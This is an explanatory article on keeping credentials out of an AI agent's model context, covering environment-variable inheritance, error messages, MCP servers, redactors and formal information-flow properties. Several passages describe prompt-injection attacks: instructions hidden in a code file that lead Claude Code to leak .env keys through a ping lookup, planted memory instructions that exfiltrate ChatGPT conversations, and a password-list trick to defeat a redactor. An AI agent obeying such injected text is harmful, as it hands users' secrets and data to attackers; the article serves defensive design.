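# Information-flow properties for agent tool systems: showing that secrets and environment variables never reach the model

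## How an agent's tools come to hold secrets the model should not see

In an AI agent, a language model works through a task by calling tools that search files, query a database, run commands or send messages. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the field as AI models that act for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Many tools work only with a credential, such as a password or an access key, which the model itself does not need to know. Engineers therefore try to build agents whose tools can use a credential while the model can never read it. To claim that an agent has this property is to make a claim about information flow, meaning where data in a system can and cannot travel.

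### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an online shop lets its staff ask an agent about orders. The agent's model only turns input into output. An ordinary program, the harness, builds the model's input, runs the functions or programs (called tools) that the model requests, and returns their results. The shop has a tool named query_orders, which takes a database query and returns rows.

An employee asks an agent how many orders shipped last week. The harness sends the model a request containing the question, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each tool, with a schema that lists its arguments. The model context is all the text and other data in one such request. The model replies with a structured block that contains the tool name `query_orders` and a database query as its argument. The harness reads the block, connects to the database, runs the query and gets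 back 412. It then sends a second request containing everything in the first, the model's reply and the query result. The model now answers the user in a sentence and the loop ends, though a harder question might take thirty rounds.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for the company's Claude models and specifies that the model receives the schema the developer wrote and the result the developer's code returned, but never the code itself. The model does not receive the database password either. The function query_orders uses it to open the connection, and neither the schema nor the number 412 contains it.

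So the model ordinarily does not receive the password, even without special precautions. But a simple harness passes on whatever text the function returns, including any password in it. Because each request repeats the conversation so far, a password in one result is sent again with every later request until the session ends or the harness trims its history. For some tools, the harness also cannot inspect the results before the model receives them. For example, Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers and normally passes the output to the model before the developer's program receives any of it.

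### Why credentials sit in environment variables

The function query_orders needs a password. If the developer writes it into the source code, everyone with a copy of the code has the password. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, part of a guide to building web applications, proposes testing whether the owner could publish the code at any moment without compromising a credential. It calls separate configuration files a great improvement, but warns that developers can easily add them to the shared code by mistake, so it recommends environment variables instead. Hosting companies also recommend them; Heroku's *Configuration and Config Vars* uses file storage credentials as its example.

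An environment variable is a named setting that belongs to a running program, or process. The Linux manual page *environ(7)* defines a process's environment as a list of strings, by convention in the form name=value, so the shop's server might hold one that begins DB_PASSWORD=. An administrator can set it with a single command before starting the harness. When a process creates another, the child inherits a copy of the parent's environment by default. A developer can give the child a different set, but Python's standard function for running another program passes on the current environment unless the call specifies a replacement. The operating system does not distinguish secret settings from harmless ones, so a child that needs only the list of folders where programs live also gets DB_PASSWORD by default.

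This matters little when the developer chose the child programs, but a good deal when one of the tools is a shell, which runs whatever command the model writes. Coding agents nearly always have a shell, and the harness around them often holds the key it uses to pay for access to the model. Claude Code can read that key from the variable ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*. Users can also list variables in a settings file, and Claude Code copies them into its environment. One version of that file is shared with the project's code, so a key placed there fails the Twelve-Factor test.

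OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to start every shell command with its own full environment, so anything the shell tool ran could read OPENAI_API_KEY. Bolin (2025) described this in *feat*, the message attached to the source code change that stopped it. In his demonstration, the command printenv OPENAI_API_KEY, run inside Codex's sandbox (a set of restrictions on what a command may touch), printed the key before the change and nothing after it. If a model had issued the same command before the change, the key would have come back as an ordinary tool result.

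Bolin's change cut the default down to a core set of variables such as HOME and PATH, and dropped any variable with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in its name. A later revision of Codex went back to passing on the full environment by default, leaving users to choose a narrower set themselves. One reason to pass on more variables is that some commands need a credential, as Bolin acknowledged. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* still describes the filter on names, but DB_PASSWORD contains none of the three words, so it would pass through with full inheritance. Codex's hosted version is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the secrets that a user configures there are available while the machine is being set up, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work.

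### Sources, sinks and paths

Security engineers use a few terms for such cases, which the shop's database tool illustrates. The variable DB_PASSWORD is a source, the place where protected data starts. The model context is the sink, the place that data must not reach. A path is a chain of steps by which data can get from the source to the sink. A model-visible channel is any route by which data enters the context. Tool results are the most obvious channel, but error messages and tool descriptions are also channels.

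Suppose the database is down. The library that makes the connection raises an error containing the full connection address, including the password. The harness returns this error to the model, as it does every error, because error messages often help a model correct a bad query. The password has passed from the environment through the function and the library into the error message, and then into the model's context, without anyone attacking the system.

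If the agent also has a shell tool, secrets in the environment can reach the model without going through query_orders. The shell's child process inherits the environment, and if it runs printenv, the output puts those secrets in the model's context. Even a perfectly written query_orders would leave this path open, so reviewing one tool is not enough to rule out leaks. Designers state the aim for the whole system, which is that no path leads from a secret to anything the model reads except through an approved filter.

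Such a filter is a redactor, which removes secret values from data as it moves along a path. In *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, joe-b-security built one into a small coding agent. It holds a list of the real secrets and replaces any in a tool's output with a fixed marker before the output enters the session history. In one trial, the agent printed the file that held the secrets, and a later search of all session files, traces and logs found no copy of the real value. This is good evidence that the redactor works when a secret appears verbatim, though it comes from one run with one small model. But the redactor compares exact text and skips values shorter than eight characters, so it would miss a seven-character password, or a longer one that a program had already converted into another encoding. The harness therefore also uses a broker, which adds the real credential to a request only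 after the request has left the agent.

### MCP servers and skills

Most agents use some tools that their developer did not write. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting harnesses to tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to any harness. Codex can start such a server as a process on the user's machine, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for which environment variables to forward to it. An outside supplier's program may therefore hold the shop's password while its tool descriptions and results go into the model context.

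An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts for one kind of job, such as posting to a company chat. In Codex, a skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md. The instructions enter the model's context when the agent uses the skill, while the scripts run as ordinary programs.

Developers sometimes write the credential into these texts. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* gives the example of a chat skill whose instructions contain the access token for the chat service. It also shows a tool for sending phone notifications whose schema requires the service's key as an argument. The model has to fill in that argument, so the developer puts the real key in the system prompt, which is sent to the model with every request.

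Auth0 corrects this by deleting the argument and having the function fetch the key from an environment variable when it sends the message. The model then supplies only the recipient and the message. Auth0, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, concludes that a secret can safely be on the same machine as the agent, even within reach of the same process, provided it never enters the context. This is right for an agent whose only tool is that function, as long as the function's results and errors don't contain the key. If the agent also has a shell tool that inherits environment variables as Bolin described, the model can obtain the key with one command.

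### Why a secret in the context counts as exposed

It is reasonable to treat a password as lost once a model has read it, even if the model never repeats it, because the owner no longer controls where it goes.

The main reason to keep secrets from the model is prompt injection, in which text the model reads gets it to follow an attacker's instructions. A web page, a customer's email or a comment in a code file can carry such text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that models are vulnerable because they receive trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream, and that persistent attackers have repeatedly found ways around the markings developers use to separate the two.

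The paper describes an attack on Claude Code. The attacker hid instructions in a code file for the agent to read API keys from a .env file, where developers commonly keep environment variables for local work, and then run ping, a harmless-looking command that checks whether another computer responds. Ping has to look up a computer's name before contacting it. The attacker had the agent put the keys in that name, so the lookup sent them to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ping was on its list of commands to run without asking.

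Telling the model to keep the secret is a weak remedy. Auth0 advises against relying on an instruction such as "never reveal this token", because a model is not certain to follow it. Christodorescu and colleagues note more generally that a safeguard that is right 99 per cent of the time leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to exploit, and an attacker can usually try more than once. Better training helps by lowering the odds of a successful attack, but it cannot guarantee the safety of a password that an attacker needs to obtain only once.

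Text from the context can also be stored elsewhere. Codex can keep a history file on the user's machine, and a company can turn on log export to a monitoring system, which is off by default. Codex redacts the user's prompts from these logs unless configured otherwise, but the log entry for each tool result includes a snippet of the output. That snippet could contain the password from the shop's Monday error message, which anyone with access to the monitoring system could then read. Codex also has an optional memory feature that draws on past sessions and adds material to future ones, so a secret could in principle return to the context days later.

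With a hosted model, each request, including any secrets in it, goes to the servers of the company that runs the model. If the harness sends its traffic through a gateway, the gateway's operator receives it too. Running the model on the user's own machine, as joe-b-security did in the trials, avoids this but doesn't protect against injection or exposure through logs. Auth0 points out that when a credential enters the context, no error appears and no log entry records the event, so an owner who does find out has little choice but to replace the credential.

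### Keeping a secret out, and controlling what leaves

Keeping a secret out of the context is a different goal from controlling what leaves a context that already holds private data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly distinguishes limiting what an agent can access from constraining what happens to information once the agent has it.

The first aim, keeping secrets from the model, could not have prevented another attack in that paper, because the model had to read the stolen data to do its job. The attack planted instructions in the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac application, which from then on sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. The application could have stopped outside text from being saved to its memory, or limited the servers to which it would send data. Claude Code could have prevented the theft of keys through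 ping by blocking the command, but keeping the keys somewhere the agent could not read would also have worked.

When the model must read private data, the control on outgoing data has to determine which parts of the model's output derive from which parts of its input. Models mix all their inputs together, and the paper lists separating them again as an unsolved research problem. A credential that never enters the model's context avoids this problem, because it passes only through ordinary software that engineers can inspect and test.

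The protection covers only the credential. In the shop, an injected instruction could still make the model call query_orders and ask for every customer's address. The tool would log in with a password the model has never seen and return the addresses.

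## Stating the property as a forbidden path

Checking that secrets reach the model only through an approved filter requires first deciding what counts as a path. A password can be copied into the model's context, or it can affect the context without appearing there, for instance by determining which error message a tool returns. Some definitions of secure information flow cover both cases, while others cover only copying.

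### Noninterference

The classic strong definition is noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for groups of users. Group G does not interfere with group H if nothing G's members do affects what H's members see.

They model a system as a machine that starts in a fixed state. Users issue commands, which may change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who issued it. Write see(u, w) for what user u sees after the machine has run w, and purge(G, w) for the same sequence without the commands from G's members. G does not interfere with H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H:

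see(u, w) = see(u, purge(G, w))

The "users" can also be processes. In the shop, G is the administrator who sets DB_PASSWORD, and H is the model, which sees the model context. The output function must include everything the observer receives from the system. Goguen and Meseguer assume that it does, and do not consider what users learn by other means.

Deleting the administrator's command would leave query_orders with no password, so for credentials it is easier to change the secret than to remove it. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, uses a definition based on changing the secret. If the program runs from two starting memories that agree on all public data, and both runs finish, the observer must see the same output.

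Suppose DB_PASSWORD is heron-4417 in one run of the shop's agent and plover-9032 in another. Everything else is the same, including the question and the orders, and the database accepts whichever password the run uses. If the model reads 412 both times and the two contexts match exactly, this pair shows no interference. If both runs are repeated with the database down, one error message contains heron-4417 and the other contains plover-9032. The contexts then differ, and this pair alone refutes noninterference.

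The database has to accept both passwords for the comparison to be fair. With a wrong password, the model would receive "login refused" instead of 412. Any tool that logs in and reports the outcome reveals whether its credential works, so it cannot satisfy noninterference over all possible passwords. A reviewer can limit the comparison to runs with valid passwords, but should state this restriction, because it allows whether the password works to reach the model.

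Models also often choose their words partly at random, so two contexts can differ for reasons unrelated to the password. A fair comparison holds those random choices fixed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats the model as a deterministic function in its formal analysis.

### Why the definition compares runs

Many security rules apply to one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. An auditor with a complete log of a run can tell whether that run broke the rule.

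Noninterference, by contrast, may not be checkable from the log of a single run. Suppose the log shows that the model read the number 10. That could be the number of late orders or the length of the password heron-4417. If the same session with the eleven-character password plover-9032 produces 11, the number depends on the password. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a system's whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the formal languages that researchers have since developed for stating and checking such properties.

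This also affects whether a proof about a design still holds for the finished program. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The design does not specify which. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that requires only this. A programmer could then build a version that always outputs the secret bit. The design allows each of these outputs, but the program leaks the secret on every run. If a design satisfies a rule about single runs, so does any program whose runs are all allowed by the design, but this may not be true of noninterference.

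### Labels and the lattice

Nobody can compare every pair of runs of a real agent. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) had already described a way to check individual steps instead. Every place that holds data has a security class, now usually called a label, and a flow relation specifies which labels may flow into which. The simplest version has two labels, L for public data and H for confidential data, and allows data to flow from L to H but not from H to L.

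Data computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels, which is the lowest label to which all the inputs may flow. The join of L and H is H. Denning shows that, under mild assumptions, the labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a join and a greatest lower bound.

In the shop, the database's host name is L and the password is H. The connection address contains both, so it is H. An error message that quotes the address is also H. The model context is L. Adding the error message to the context would move H data into an L place, so a checker can reject that step without a second run.

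The flow relation is transitive, so if A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C. Without this rule, a programmer could make a forbidden copy from A to C through two permitted copies. Transitivity also means that a sequence of steps is secure if each step is secure, so a checker can verify the steps one at a time.

Labels can be more detailed than "public" or "confidential". Costa and colleagues use sets of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text derived from both. The usual default is to label model-generated text with the join of the labels on all the model's inputs, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

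Credentials cause a problem for this scheme. The function query_orders uses a public query and a confidential password to obtain the number 412. If the checker treats both as inputs to the result, it labels 412 as H and the model may not read it, which protects the password but makes the tool useless. Goguen and Meseguer made a related complaint that methods that trace every potential flow leave the analyst with many cases that cannot occur.

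Designers therefore need a point at which approved data can pass from H to L. Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows this through channel control, a policy under which two groups may affect each other only through a named set of commands. Such a policy is not transitive. The password may flow to a filter, and the filter's output to the context, but the password may not flow directly to the context. Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, credits a 1992 report from the research institute SRI International with what Reid considers the accepted extension of noninterference to such policies.

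### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

A simpler property is easier to check on a design. Let S be the set of sources, K the set of sinks and N the set of sanitizers, the program-analysis term for filters such as redactors. The property is that no flow runs from S to K without passing through N.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this triple to search 48,682 published agent skills for flaws. In one search, the sources are credentials, the sinks are the places where a program prints its output, and the sanitizers are calls to redaction functions. Printing counts as a sink because the harness inserts the printed output into the model's context.

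On an information-flow graph, where a directed edge means that data can pass from one node to the next, this becomes a question of reachability. We can answer it by deleting every node in N, along with its edges, and searching from S. If the search reaches K, it must have followed a path that avoids N. Conversely, any path from S to K that avoids N survives the deletion, so the search will reach K. The property therefore holds exactly when the search fails to reach K.

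The search keeps a list of nodes to visit, starting with the sources. It takes a node from the list, follows each edge out of it and adds any node it has not seen before. It stops when the list is empty. Each node enters the list at most once, and the search follows each edge at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges.

A graph can have far more paths than nodes or edges, but the search does not have to list every path. For example, a chain of thirty forks, each with two branches that rejoin before the next fork, has 91 nodes and 120 edges but more than a billion paths from end to end.

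The same check takes three lines in Datalog, a language of logical rules in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
reached(X) :- source(X), not sanitizer(X).
reached(Y) :- reached(X), edge(X, Y), not sanitizer(Y).
leak(X)    :- reached(X), sink(X).
```

The property holds if these rules produce no leak. The search can recover the path of any leak it finds by recording the node from which it first reached each other node. When there is no leak, a colleague can check the result from the list of reached nodes. The list should include every source and no sink, and every edge leaving a listed node should lead to another listed node or to a sanitizer.

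A path shows only that data could flow along it. Li and colleagues stress that a flow from the agent's input to a dangerous function is necessary but not sufficient for an attack on a skill's code, because the attacker must also get the agent to pass on the harmful input. A reviewer should investigate a reported path before calling it a leak.

### A six-node example

A small diagram of the shop's agent has six nodes:

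- E, the launch environment, which holds the database password
- D, the database tool
- B, the shell tool
- L, the debug log (in this diagram, L no longer means the public label)
- R, the redactor
- C, the model context

The designer has drawn seven edges.

| Edge | What can pass along it |
|---|---|
| E→D | The password, which the tool uses to log in |
| D→R | Query results and error messages |
| B→R | The output of shell commands |
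| R→C | Whatever remains after redaction |
| D→L | Details of each database connection |
| C→B | Commands that the model writes |
| C→D | Queries that the model writes |

The designer claims two properties:

- **Property 1:** every path from E to C passes R.
- **Property 2:** every path from E to B passes R.

Property 1 expresses the aim of keeping the password from the model. Property 2 matters because the shell can do more with a password than show it to the model. A command could send the password to another computer, as in the ping attack on Claude Code. It could also re-encode the password before printing it, so that an exact-text redactor would miss it. Property 1 would still hold on the diagram, because the output had passed through R.

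We check both properties by deleting R, which removes the edges D→R, B→R and R→C and leaves E→D, D→L, C→B and C→D. A search from E reaches D, then L, and stops there because L has no outgoing edges. It never reaches C or B, so both properties hold on the diagram. The password may well be in the debug log, but neither property forbids that.

Suppose a developer decides the model needs complete database errors and sends them directly to the context, which adds the edge D→C. With R deleted, the search now goes from E to D to C, and then along C→B to the shell. This one change breaks both properties, and the search returns the path E→D→C, which shows where to start the repair.

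The choice of nodes also affects the result. D stands for the whole database tool, so the diagram allows the password to pass from D to R even if the tool's code returns only rows. Combining ordinary components into one node can cause false alarms, but it cannot hide a path if the node keeps all their edges to other components. Combining a sanitizer with other components is dangerous because it can hide a path. If the designer drew the entire harness as one sanitizer node because it contains a redactor, the check would delete every route through the harness, including any that bypassed the redactor.

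### Faulty redactors, control decisions and side channels

The search deletes R without examining what it does, so a redactor that returned its input unchanged would also pass the check. In the automated part of their study, Li and colleagues treat calls to functions with redaction-like names as sanitizers, but a name doesn't show that a function removes anything. A reviewer has to determine separately what the redactor does to each form in which a secret could reach it.

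Another gap concerns information that passes through a program's decisions. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program transfers data or something computed from it, from implicit flows, in which a secret determines whether a step happens. In her example, "if a = 0 then b := 0", the program sets b to 0 only if a is 0. If b starts at some other value, anyone who later reads b can tell whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran.

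This makes implicit flows hard to catch by labelling data as a program runs. Denning discusses a short program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton in which a is secret and every variable is either true or false:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose the system raises a variable's label only when an assignment to it runs. If a is true, the program skips the assignment to c, so c stays false and public. The last line then sets b to true, and b stays public because it depended only on c. If a is false, c becomes true and confidential, but the program skips the last assignment, so b stays false and public. In both cases, b equals the secret a but is labelled public. Denning's remedy is to analyse the program in advance and raise c's label after the test, whether or not the assignment runs.

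Redaction can itself create an implicit flow. To recognise the database password, R needs a copy of it, so an accurate diagram would also have an edge E→R. The reachability results would not change, because the search deletes R. But suppose an injected instruction makes the model run a command that prints ten thousand common passwords, each beside the same word spelled backwards. If the shop's password is on the list, R replaces it with a marker and leaves the reversed spelling next to it. The model can work out the password from that, although the shell never had it and all the output passed through R. This attack fails against a long random password, which would not be on any such list.

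Timing and size can also carry information. A program might check a password one character at a time and stop at the first mistake. If the harness reports how long each command took, a longer time suggests that more of the guess is correct. A redactor that prints one asterisk per character reveals the password's length, which a fixed marker would conceal. Denning's model excludes covert channels, such as a process's effect on system load. Costa and colleagues likewise exclude timing and network packet length. A graph includes such channels only if its author draws edges for them, and R would need to remove the differences in timing or size as well as the text.

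### Explicit secrecy

Some systems deliberately limit their guarantee to explicit flows. Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that labels data as it works and blocks tool calls that break its policies. They claim that this kind of tracking guarantees explicit secrecy, a confidentiality property defined by Schoepe and colleagues.

The definition also compares two starting points, but it holds the sequence of steps fixed. Let g be the combined effect of the steps an agent has taken so far in a run from a data store d1. Let d2 be any store with the same public entries as d1 but possibly different secrets. Explicit secrecy holds if g(d1) and g(d2) have the same public entries at every point in every run.

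Three one-line programs show how this differs from noninterference. In each, h is secret and the observer reads the final value of l.

| Program | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| l := h + 1 | Fails | Fails |
| if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2 | Fails | Holds |
| if h = 0 then l := h else l := 0 | Holds | Fails |

The program l := h + 1 fails both tests because it copies information about the secret into l. In the program that sets l to 1 or 2, the final value reveals whether h was 0. Explicit secrecy still holds, because a run that starts with h at 0 takes the step "set l to 1", which gives 1 whatever the secret is.

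The program in the last row always leaves l at 0, so it reveals nothing about h. But a run that starts with h at 0 takes the step "set l to h", and applying that step to a store where h is 5 would put 5 in l. Explicit secrecy therefore rejects the program even though it is harmless. Schoepe and colleagues point out that neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other. People often describe explicit secrecy as a weaker form of noninterference, and it is weaker in that it ignores implicit flows.

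Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. Under noninterference, an agent that had called a tool that might read secret data could hardly call any tool that might write somewhere public, since even the decision to make the call could reveal something about the data. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tool that tracks private data in mobile apps, make the same compromise. In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld explore the options between tracking data alone and tracking both data and control decisions.

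Ignoring implicit flows is often a reasonable compromise when the secret is a long random password, because one yes-or-no answer reveals very little of it. It is a poor compromise when the secret is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a customer has missed a payment. It is riskier if an attacker can make the agent repeat a test thousands of times.

The guarantee also depends on what the adversary can see. Costa and colleagues consider an adversary who sees what tools write to public places but not the model's inputs or replies. FIDES can therefore satisfy explicit secrecy while confidential data is in the model's context. To use this definition to keep the shop's password from the model, a designer would have to count the context as a public place.

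### What "proved" means for the diagram

Goguen and Meseguer divide the work of securing a system into four stages: finding out what its users need, writing those needs as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They note that only verification is purely mathematical. The search on the six-node diagram is part of verification, and it proves that every path from E to C or B in the diagram passes through R.

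A stronger conclusion is possible if the diagram is complete, meaning that it has an edge for every way one component can influence another. Suppose two runs differ only in the password, with the same user input and random choices, and R produces the same output at the same moments in both. Then the model context and the shell must also be the same in both.

To see why, suppose B or C differed between the two runs, and consider the first moment at which either did. C receives data only from R, whose output is the same in both runs. B receives data only from C, which had been the same up to that moment. Neither could have been the first to differ, so neither differs. The same argument works for any complete graph, because a change in the secret can affect only the nodes that the search reaches, as long as the sanitizers' outputs stay the same.

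The conclusion therefore assumes that R's output does not depend on the password and that the diagram contains every flow in the real system. The search cannot check either assumption. R would violate the first if it passed on "login refused" for one password and 412 for another, or if it marked the correct guess in a list. If the diagram were missing an edge, the proof would still be correct for the diagram, but the running agent could leak the password.

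Denning warns that even her analysis of a program's own code cannot verify flows that the program does not specify. For example, a faulty language implementation might let a program read past the end of an array, and a hardware fault could make a certified program insecure.

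## Listing every source and every channel the model can read

The search for forbidden paths covers only what is in the diagram, so before drawing the diagram, a designer needs to list every source and every channel the model can read.

### The sources

To list the sources, a reviewer can go through each process, such as the harness, an MCP server or a shell command, and note which variables it holds, which files it can open and which network addresses it can reach. Most secrets are in one of eight places.

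| Source | Typical contents | How a secret can leave it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's environment | DB_PASSWORD, the key for the model provider | Child processes inherit a copy |
| Configuration and .env files | Keys, settings for MCP servers | The harness loads them, and file-reading tools can open them |
| Credential stores | Cloud keys, SSH keys, a system keychain | Commands can read the files or query the keychain |
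| Command-line arguments | A database address with its password | The command `ps` can list them |
| Process information kept by the operating system | On Linux, each process's arguments and starting environment, under /proc | Other processes of the same user can usually read it |
| Cloud metadata service | Temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account | Any program on the machine can request them from a fixed local address |
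| Version-control settings | Access tokens inside repository addresses | The command `git remote -v` prints the addresses |
| Tokens issued at run time | Login tokens, browser cookies | The harness or a server keeps them in memory or a file |

A harness can hold secrets that don't appear in the settings file it loads. According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, the company's coding agent replaces references such as $MY_API_TOKEN with their values when it loads its settings. It also automatically loads a .env file from each extension's folder. OpenAI says Codex snapshots the shell environment by default to speed up repeated commands, so a reviewer should check where the snapshot is and what it contains.

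Some developers add .env to an ignore file such as .claudeignore, which lists files the agent should not open. Auth0 points out that this limits only what the agent reads on its own, and does not filter what the developer's code puts in the prompt. The .env file therefore stays on the list of sources.

The list should also include credential stores, even when commands run in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* stated in June 2026 that sandboxed commands in Claude Code could by default write only to the working directory but read almost every file on the computer. The readable files include those in the folders where developers usually keep cloud and SSH keys, unless the user blocks access to those folders.

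Secrets in command-line arguments often come from the configuration of an MCP server. *6 Ways AI Agents Leak Your Secrets*, by JasperNoBoxDev, shows a configuration that starts a database server with the full connection address, including the password, as an argument. The author promotes a tool for storing secrets, but the configuration is realistic.

Tokens issued at run time are harder to list because they may not exist when the reviewer looks. According to Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, when a user logs in to a remote MCP server, Gemini CLI saves the token in a file and refreshes it when it expires. A redactor that loads its list of secrets at startup would not recognise a token issued later.

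### The channels

The last column of the next table assumes a text redactor that filters tool results, like R in the six-node diagram.

| Channel | Who writes it | When it enters the context | Does the redactor see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return values | The tool's code or an MCP server | After each call | Yes |
| A command's standard output and standard error | The command and every program it starts | When the command ends, or in parts as it runs | Yes, but it can miss a secret split across two parts |
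| Exception text | The failing code, its libraries or the harness | In place of a result | Only if errors take the same route as results |
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | The tool's developer or an MCP server | With every request | No |
| MCP resources, the files or records a server offers | The server | When the user or model asks for one | Not if the harness adds it to the user's message |
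| MCP prompts, a server's message templates | The server | When the user picks one | No |
| System prompt, instruction files and skills | The developer, the user or anyone who can edit the project | At the start, or when the agent uses the skill | No |
| Files and logs read back | Any program that can write to them | When a tool opens them | Yes |
| Screenshots | Every program visible on the screen | After a tool captures the screen | No, because it searches only text |
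| Memory | A model, from past sessions | At the start of a later session | No |
| Summaries of earlier context | A model | When the context nears its size limit | No |
| Messages from other agents | Another model | When that agent reports back | Only if the harness treats them as tool results |
| Facts about the machine | The harness | At the start or before each request | No |
| The conversation | The user and the model | With every request | No |

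A tool's definition reaches the model even if the tool is never called, which makes it easy to overlook. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38* that a tool's description is free text that the protocol does not validate, and that a schema can also contain descriptions of individual arguments. If the shop's server wrote its description at startup as "queries the orders database at" followed by the connection address, every request to the model would contain the password in that address.

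Instruction files can also come from outside the project. Many harnesses search the folders above it for files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and add their contents to the system prompt, according to *Your Agent Harness Has More Privilege Than Your Agent* (Sarig, 2026). A test password noted in such a file two folders up would therefore reach the model.

Memory and summaries contain text that a model wrote after reading something else. If the redactor misses a secret in a tool result, a summary can preserve it after the harness has dropped the original. The summary might also describe the password as "heron, a hyphen, then 4417", which an exact-text redactor would not match. OpenAI specified in June 2026 that Codex's optional memory feature draws on sessions that used MCP tools or web search unless the user excludes them.

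A harness usually inserts harmless facts, such as the date, the operating system and the current folder. Sarig describes browser agents whose harness fills in the login form itself and then adds a message that it has logged in. That message is safe if the harness writes fixed text, but it exposes a secret if the harness copies in the address of the page after login and that address contains a session token.

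### How a child process inherits a secret

In the shop's agent, a password can travel from the environment to the model in five steps:

1. An administrator sets DB_PASSWORD and starts the harness, which receives the variable in its environment.
2. An employee asks why a test is failing, and the model requests the command that runs the tests.
3. The harness starts a shell with a copy of its own environment. The shell starts the test program, which receives another copy.
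4. The test fails, and the test program prints all its environment variables to help with debugging.
5. The harness collects the output and adds it to the model context.

Neither the employee nor the model asked for the password, and the command does not mention it. This inheritance can also begin one process earlier, when another program starts the agent. Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation*, the documentation for a program that launches coding agents, warns that without a filter each agent would inherit every key its operator had loaded.

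Removing a variable from the child's environment does not always stop it from reaching the model. On Linux, a command can often read the harness's initial environment through /proc. According to Anthropic, an optional Claude Code setting that strips credentials from child processes therefore also blocks this route for shell commands. A login shell can also restore a removed variable, such as DB_PASSWORD, if the user's profile script, which runs at startup, sets it. Codex allows its shell tools to use login shells by default.

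The environment variables a child process inherits vary between harnesses and can change between versions, as they did in Codex after Bolin's filter. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) notes that Codex passes on every variable by default, which surprises many developers, who assume the sandbox removes everything. MCP servers often start with fewer variables, because the SDKs (libraries for building MCP software) have their own lists of safe ones. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* documents the Python SDK, and Glama's *Codebase MCP* contains a copy of the TypeScript code.

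| Process | What it inherits by default | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Codex shell command | Everything except variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in the name | Daniel Vaughan, April 2026 |
| Codex MCP server | A restricted set, including USER and PATH | Bolin, 2025 |
| Claude Code shell command, hook or MCP server | Apparently credentials too, unless the user sets an option to strip them | Anthropic, September 2026 |
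| Gemini CLI MCP server | The harness's environment without variables that have sensitive names | Google, 2026 |
| MCP server started with the Python SDK | A fixed list of variables considered safe | Model Context Protocol, September 2026 |
| MCP server started with the TypeScript SDK | HOME, LOGNAME, PATH, SHELL, TERM and USER, except on Windows | Glama, undated copy |

The Claude Code row is an inference. Anthropic describes an option that strips credentials from shell commands, MCP servers and hooks (commands the harness runs at set points in a session). The option would have little purpose if those processes never received credentials. But Bolin wrote in 2025 that he had copied the restricted environment for Codex's MCP servers from Claude Code. Either the default changed or the restriction lets some credentials through, so a reviewer should check the installed version.

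An April 2026 copy of Gemini CLI's documentation describes a filter for shell commands that checks the values of environment variables as well as their names, so it would catch a web address containing a password even if the variable had a harmless name. A reviewer should confirm that the filter is on for the shell. Model Context Protocol's C# SDK needs a similar check because a proposed change to it includes a switch for inheriting the environment.

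The defaults also apply only to variables that servers inherit automatically. In Gemini CLI, variables the user lists for a particular MCP server skip the filter, because Google treats listing a variable as consent to share it. The Python SDK likewise adds any variables the developer specifies. The shop's database server needs DB_PASSWORD to work, so it would receive the password under any of these defaults once someone configured it properly.

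### How an exception carries a connection string

Some database libraries take care not to print passwords in their errors, but part of one can still get out. If the shop changed its password to heron@4417, query_orders might build this connection address:

```
postgresql://shop:heron@4417@db.internal/orders
```

An @ sign normally separates the password from the host name. If the password is "heron@4417", a library that splits the address at the first @ would take the password to be "heron" and the host to be "4417@db.internal". The error message for the failed host lookup would then include half the password, and a redactor searching for "heron@4417" would not match it.

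Often the redactor never receives the error at all. A simple harness might handle tool calls like this:

```
try:
    text = redact(run_tool(call))
except Exception as error:
    text = str(error)
add_to_context(text)
```

If run_tool raises an exception, Python jumps to the except line and skips the call to redact, so the error message enters the context unfiltered. On the six-node diagram, this path is the edge D→C, which broke both of the designer's properties.

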